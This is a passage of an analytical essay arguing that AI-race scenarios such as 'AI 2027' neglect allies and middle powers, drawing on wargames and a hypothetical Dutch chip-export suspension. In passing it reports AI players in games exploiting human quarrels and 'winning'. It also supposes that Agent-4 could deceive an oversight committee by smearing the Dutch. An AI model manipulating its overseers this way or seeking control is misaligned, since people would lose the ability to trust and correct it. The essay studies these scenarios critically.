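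Writers concerned with Latin America also describe a slower kind of dependence that doesn't require AGI. In Modern Diplomacy, Guilherme Schneider imagines a government under pressure over crime that buys cameras, facial recognition and crime-prediction software from a foreign company on credit. The police come to rely on the system. When citizens ask how often it accuses innocent people, officials reply that the code is a trade secret. If the government pressed the company for answers, it could lose the loan, technical support and future updates. Foreign software that runs ports, power grids or soy exports could constrain a government in the same way.

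A scenario author would count this government as having access to the best AI, but the more its ministries use the system, the less freely the government can decide how to police its own cities.

These writers disagree about what middle powers should do. Infobae's analysis predicts that they will have less freedom than non-aligned countries had in the Cold War, because each superpower will probably want users of its most sensitive technology to give up the other's. It warns against self-sufficiency, comparing it to the 20th-century Latin American policy of replacing imports with protected local industry, which it says did great economic damage. Suri wants groups of middle powers to build independent AI systems together. Schneider takes a position between the two, advising Brazil to build open models in Portuguese for public services and lead coalitions on uses such as farming and health,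 without trying to match the best American model.

Schneider's version looks safest for a country that doesn't know how fast AI will improve. An open model that understands Brazilian law would be useful even if progress stalled. If AI kept improving, the model would become outdated, but Brazil would have spent far less on it than on a failed rival to OpenBrain.

### Who plays the allies?

Games are a useful check on what scenario authors leave out, provided that someone plays the missing countries.

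*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI. The AI Futures Project runs exercises based on its own scenarios. Adler describes playing the rogue AI in one of these exercises in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. RAND runs a series called Day After AGI, and Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 runs of its nine scenarios by October 2025. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now counts its simulations in the hundreds. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with European officials.

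| Game | Runs | Format | Who speaks for other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43, from 2020 to 2024 | Two teams play states and two play companies; about four and a half hours | Usually the facilitator |
| AI Futures Project | About 25 before *AI 2027*, and more since | About a dozen players in Adler's game; each 30-minute round covers a few months | One player for all of Europe in at least one game |
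| Day After AGI | 52 by October 2025, and more since | About 13 players act as senior American security officials; two hours | Nobody in the standard format |
| European exercises | 3 | 15 to 20 senior officials act as cabinet ministers | German, Dutch and French officials, for their own countries |

In Intelligence Rising, the two states are normally the United States and China. Each team chooses how to allocate its research effort and takes two policy actions per turn, and the facilitator then works out the results of everyone's choices at once. If the American team courts Japan, the facilitator decides how Japan responds. The limit of two actions also discourages teams from courting other countries, because an action used on South Korea can't be used against China. Real governments have limited attention too, but the State Department can negotiate with South Korea and China in the same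 week.

Even so, the findings of Gruetzemacher and colleagues, drawn from the recollections of three senior facilitators, cast some doubt on scenarios that follow a single path. International agreements kept appearing in the games, and so did doubts about whether they would hold. Cybersecurity was often critical, and unexpected crises could change a game's course dramatically. This supports giving Russia or a Gulf host a larger part in the scenarios, since either could cause such a crisis. But the facilitators chose many of the crises, and the game's main purpose is to teach.

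The AI Futures Project's exercises come closest to showing how other countries behave under pressure. In Adler's game, the President and his chief of staff each had a player, while one person played everyone who works on AI safety. In another game, America proposed a pause much like the one in *Plan A*. China made a counterproposal but couldn't win support even from trading partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose America. Whoever spoke for Brazil acted much as Scott Alexander expects other countries to.

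The project also ran a version of the game in which China was competent and badly wanted a pause, America was less worried, and Europe had its own player. China had little to offer America, which was already winning. Nobody stopped the race, and the AIs won easily. The game started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. Daniel Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively.

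That game also produced an idea that most single-author stories lack. Missiles destroyed much of the world's stock of AI chips, and Taiwan became more important because it could replace them. Suppose Taiwan normally adds 5 per cent to the world's stock each month. If an attack destroys 60 per cent of the stock, one month's production equals 12.5 per cent of what is left. A supplier whose influence had been fading could suddenly regain it.

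RAND's standard games are less informative about allies. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a format in which a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and the players diagnose an AI crisis and recommend what America should do. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten such exercises, with 119 participants, about an AI-generated virus that escapes and causes a global pandemic. Every health ministry in the world would have to respond, and many governments would close their borders without asking Washington. If the game included a French or Indian player, the American committee might find early on that much of its plan had failed.

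In the European sessions, by contrast, Shamir and colleagues had real officials act as ministers in their own countries, which makes these sessions the best evidence of how allied governments think. But they dealt with AI safety and cyber misuse, not bargaining against Washington. A Canadian exercise, the basis for CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, also let an ally consider its own position. The obvious next step is to put American, Dutch, Japanese and Emirati players in the same game and let them threaten each other.

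### One Dutch move in October 2027

Suppose that when the Agent-4 memo leaks in *AI 2027*, the Dutch government joins the calls for a pause. Before the Oversight Committee votes, it also suspends ASML's exports of machines and spare parts to every country outside the European Union, including China, for 30 days. It offers to lift the suspension for any country that stops work on its most advanced AI and admits outside inspectors. Dutch law already requires export licences for ASML's advanced machines, so the government wouldn't need an EU vote.

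The suspension has almost no effect on AI at first, because chip factories keep some spare parts and a chip takes about three months to make. If America's stock of chips were growing by 5 per cent a month and the suspension halved one month's growth, America would have about 2.4 per cent less compute than otherwise, which would hardly affect OpenBrain.

Investors would react the same day. The American stock market rises 30 per cent in 2026 in this story, led by companies such as OpenBrain and Nvidia, so it could fall a long way. Committee members would hear from angry shareholders long before they ran out of chips. The main argument for continuing is that DeepCent is only two months behind, and the Dutch offer weakens that argument because the Dutch are asking China to stop as well.

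In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue, so two members would have to switch for it to stop. Suppose each of the six has an independent 10 per cent chance of switching after reading the memo. The chance that at least two switch is about 11 per cent. If the Dutch threat raises each member's chance to 20 per cent, the chance that the committee stops rises to about 34 per cent. But some of the four who favoured stopping might refuse to give in to foreign pressure. If each of the four also has a 10 per cent chance of switching, the chance that the committee stops falls to about 26 per cent. Real members would influence one another, but the example shows why a small push can matter when a vote is close.

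The suspension could matter even if the committee votes to continue, because it would still be in force in early November, and China makes its offer that month in the race ending. The President would then have a falling stock market, a Chinese offer and a European government that would help inspect both sides. He would be considering a deal rather than a plea, though he might still refuse because he thinks America is winning.

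Washington could retaliate hard by putting tariffs on Dutch goods, cutting the country off from American AI, or stopping the supply of the American light sources that ASML's machines need. The Dutch would have a better chance of holding out than they do in the story by Juijn and colleagues, because European leaders are already demanding the same thing and everyone's life is at stake. They would still need Germany's support within days, and the German government would be worried about its car exports.

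Agent-4 might also exploit the quarrel. In the AI Futures Project's games, AI players have used conflicts between people to get what they want. Agent-4 could tell the committee that the Dutch were acting for Beijing, and it would probably argue the case very well.

If the Dutch persuaded the committee to stop, the story would presumably follow the slowdown ending, in which they survive but end up in a world government under American control. They would have influenced the story's most important vote but no later decisions. A shrewder demand would include permanent allied seats on the committee, though asking for more would make a refusal more likely.

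Players could test much of this in games. But if a Dutch move raised the chance of a pause from 11 to 26 per cent, 20 games without a Dutch player would produce about two pauses and 20 games with one would produce about five. That difference could easily be luck. A reliable comparison would need more than 100 games of each kind, but RAND has already run hundreds of simulations.

### Is brevity a good excuse?

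Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted *AI 2027* to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, and they accept that it therefore shows only one of many possible futures. They promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which could include ones that give countries such as the Netherlands a larger role.

Brevity is a good reason to leave out Peru's elections, most finance ministries, and joint laboratories that would take decades to build. Five actors have 10 relationships between them, whereas 20 actors have 190. Few people would finish a scenario that followed all 190, and each extra event would make the whole story less likely to come true.

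A focus on American decisions is a poor reason to leave out the choices of countries on which the plot already depends. Taiwan's factories supply the chips in *AI 2027*, so its government's silence is a prediction about Taiwan, intended or not. America's duty to consult Japan is part of an American decision, so it belongs in a story about American decisions. A scenario in which Russia threatens countermeasures should explain why Russia never takes any.

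The other defence is that small states may not matter when AI moves this fast. That justifies leaving out slow remedies such as a pooled laboratory, and probably most of what Peru or Kenya could do alone in October 2027. It is a weaker reason to leave out a licence suspension or a blackout, which take days. The speed is also uncertain. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think progress in 2027 could plausibly be five times slower than in their story. At that pace, the nine months between Agent-2 and the October vote would last almost four years, long enough for most democracies to hold an election and for an embargo on new chips to do damage.

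The speed of events does not excuse the allies' failure to act beforehand. In 2026, when OpenBrain still had reasons to want British goodwill, Britain could have asked for an agreement that covered models used only inside a company.

Juijn and colleagues accept that AI could help make bioweapons or escape human control, but they deliberately left these dangers out of *Europe 2031* to focus on European sovereignty. Their reason, quoted in Science Business, is that Europe "must preserve its agency before it can do anything else". A writer may choose one subject, but their main remedy is to build enormous datacentres with American companies, which could speed up the race that creates the other dangers. Readers can't judge whether the remedy is worth that risk if the scenario leaves it out.

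Poorer countries have the best complaint. A story about a race between superpowers can reasonably leave out Senegal, but half a sentence that ends poverty everywhere is a forecast about billions of people with all the steps missing. A scenario that puts this in 2029 should include at least a guess about who pays and what happens to existing loans.
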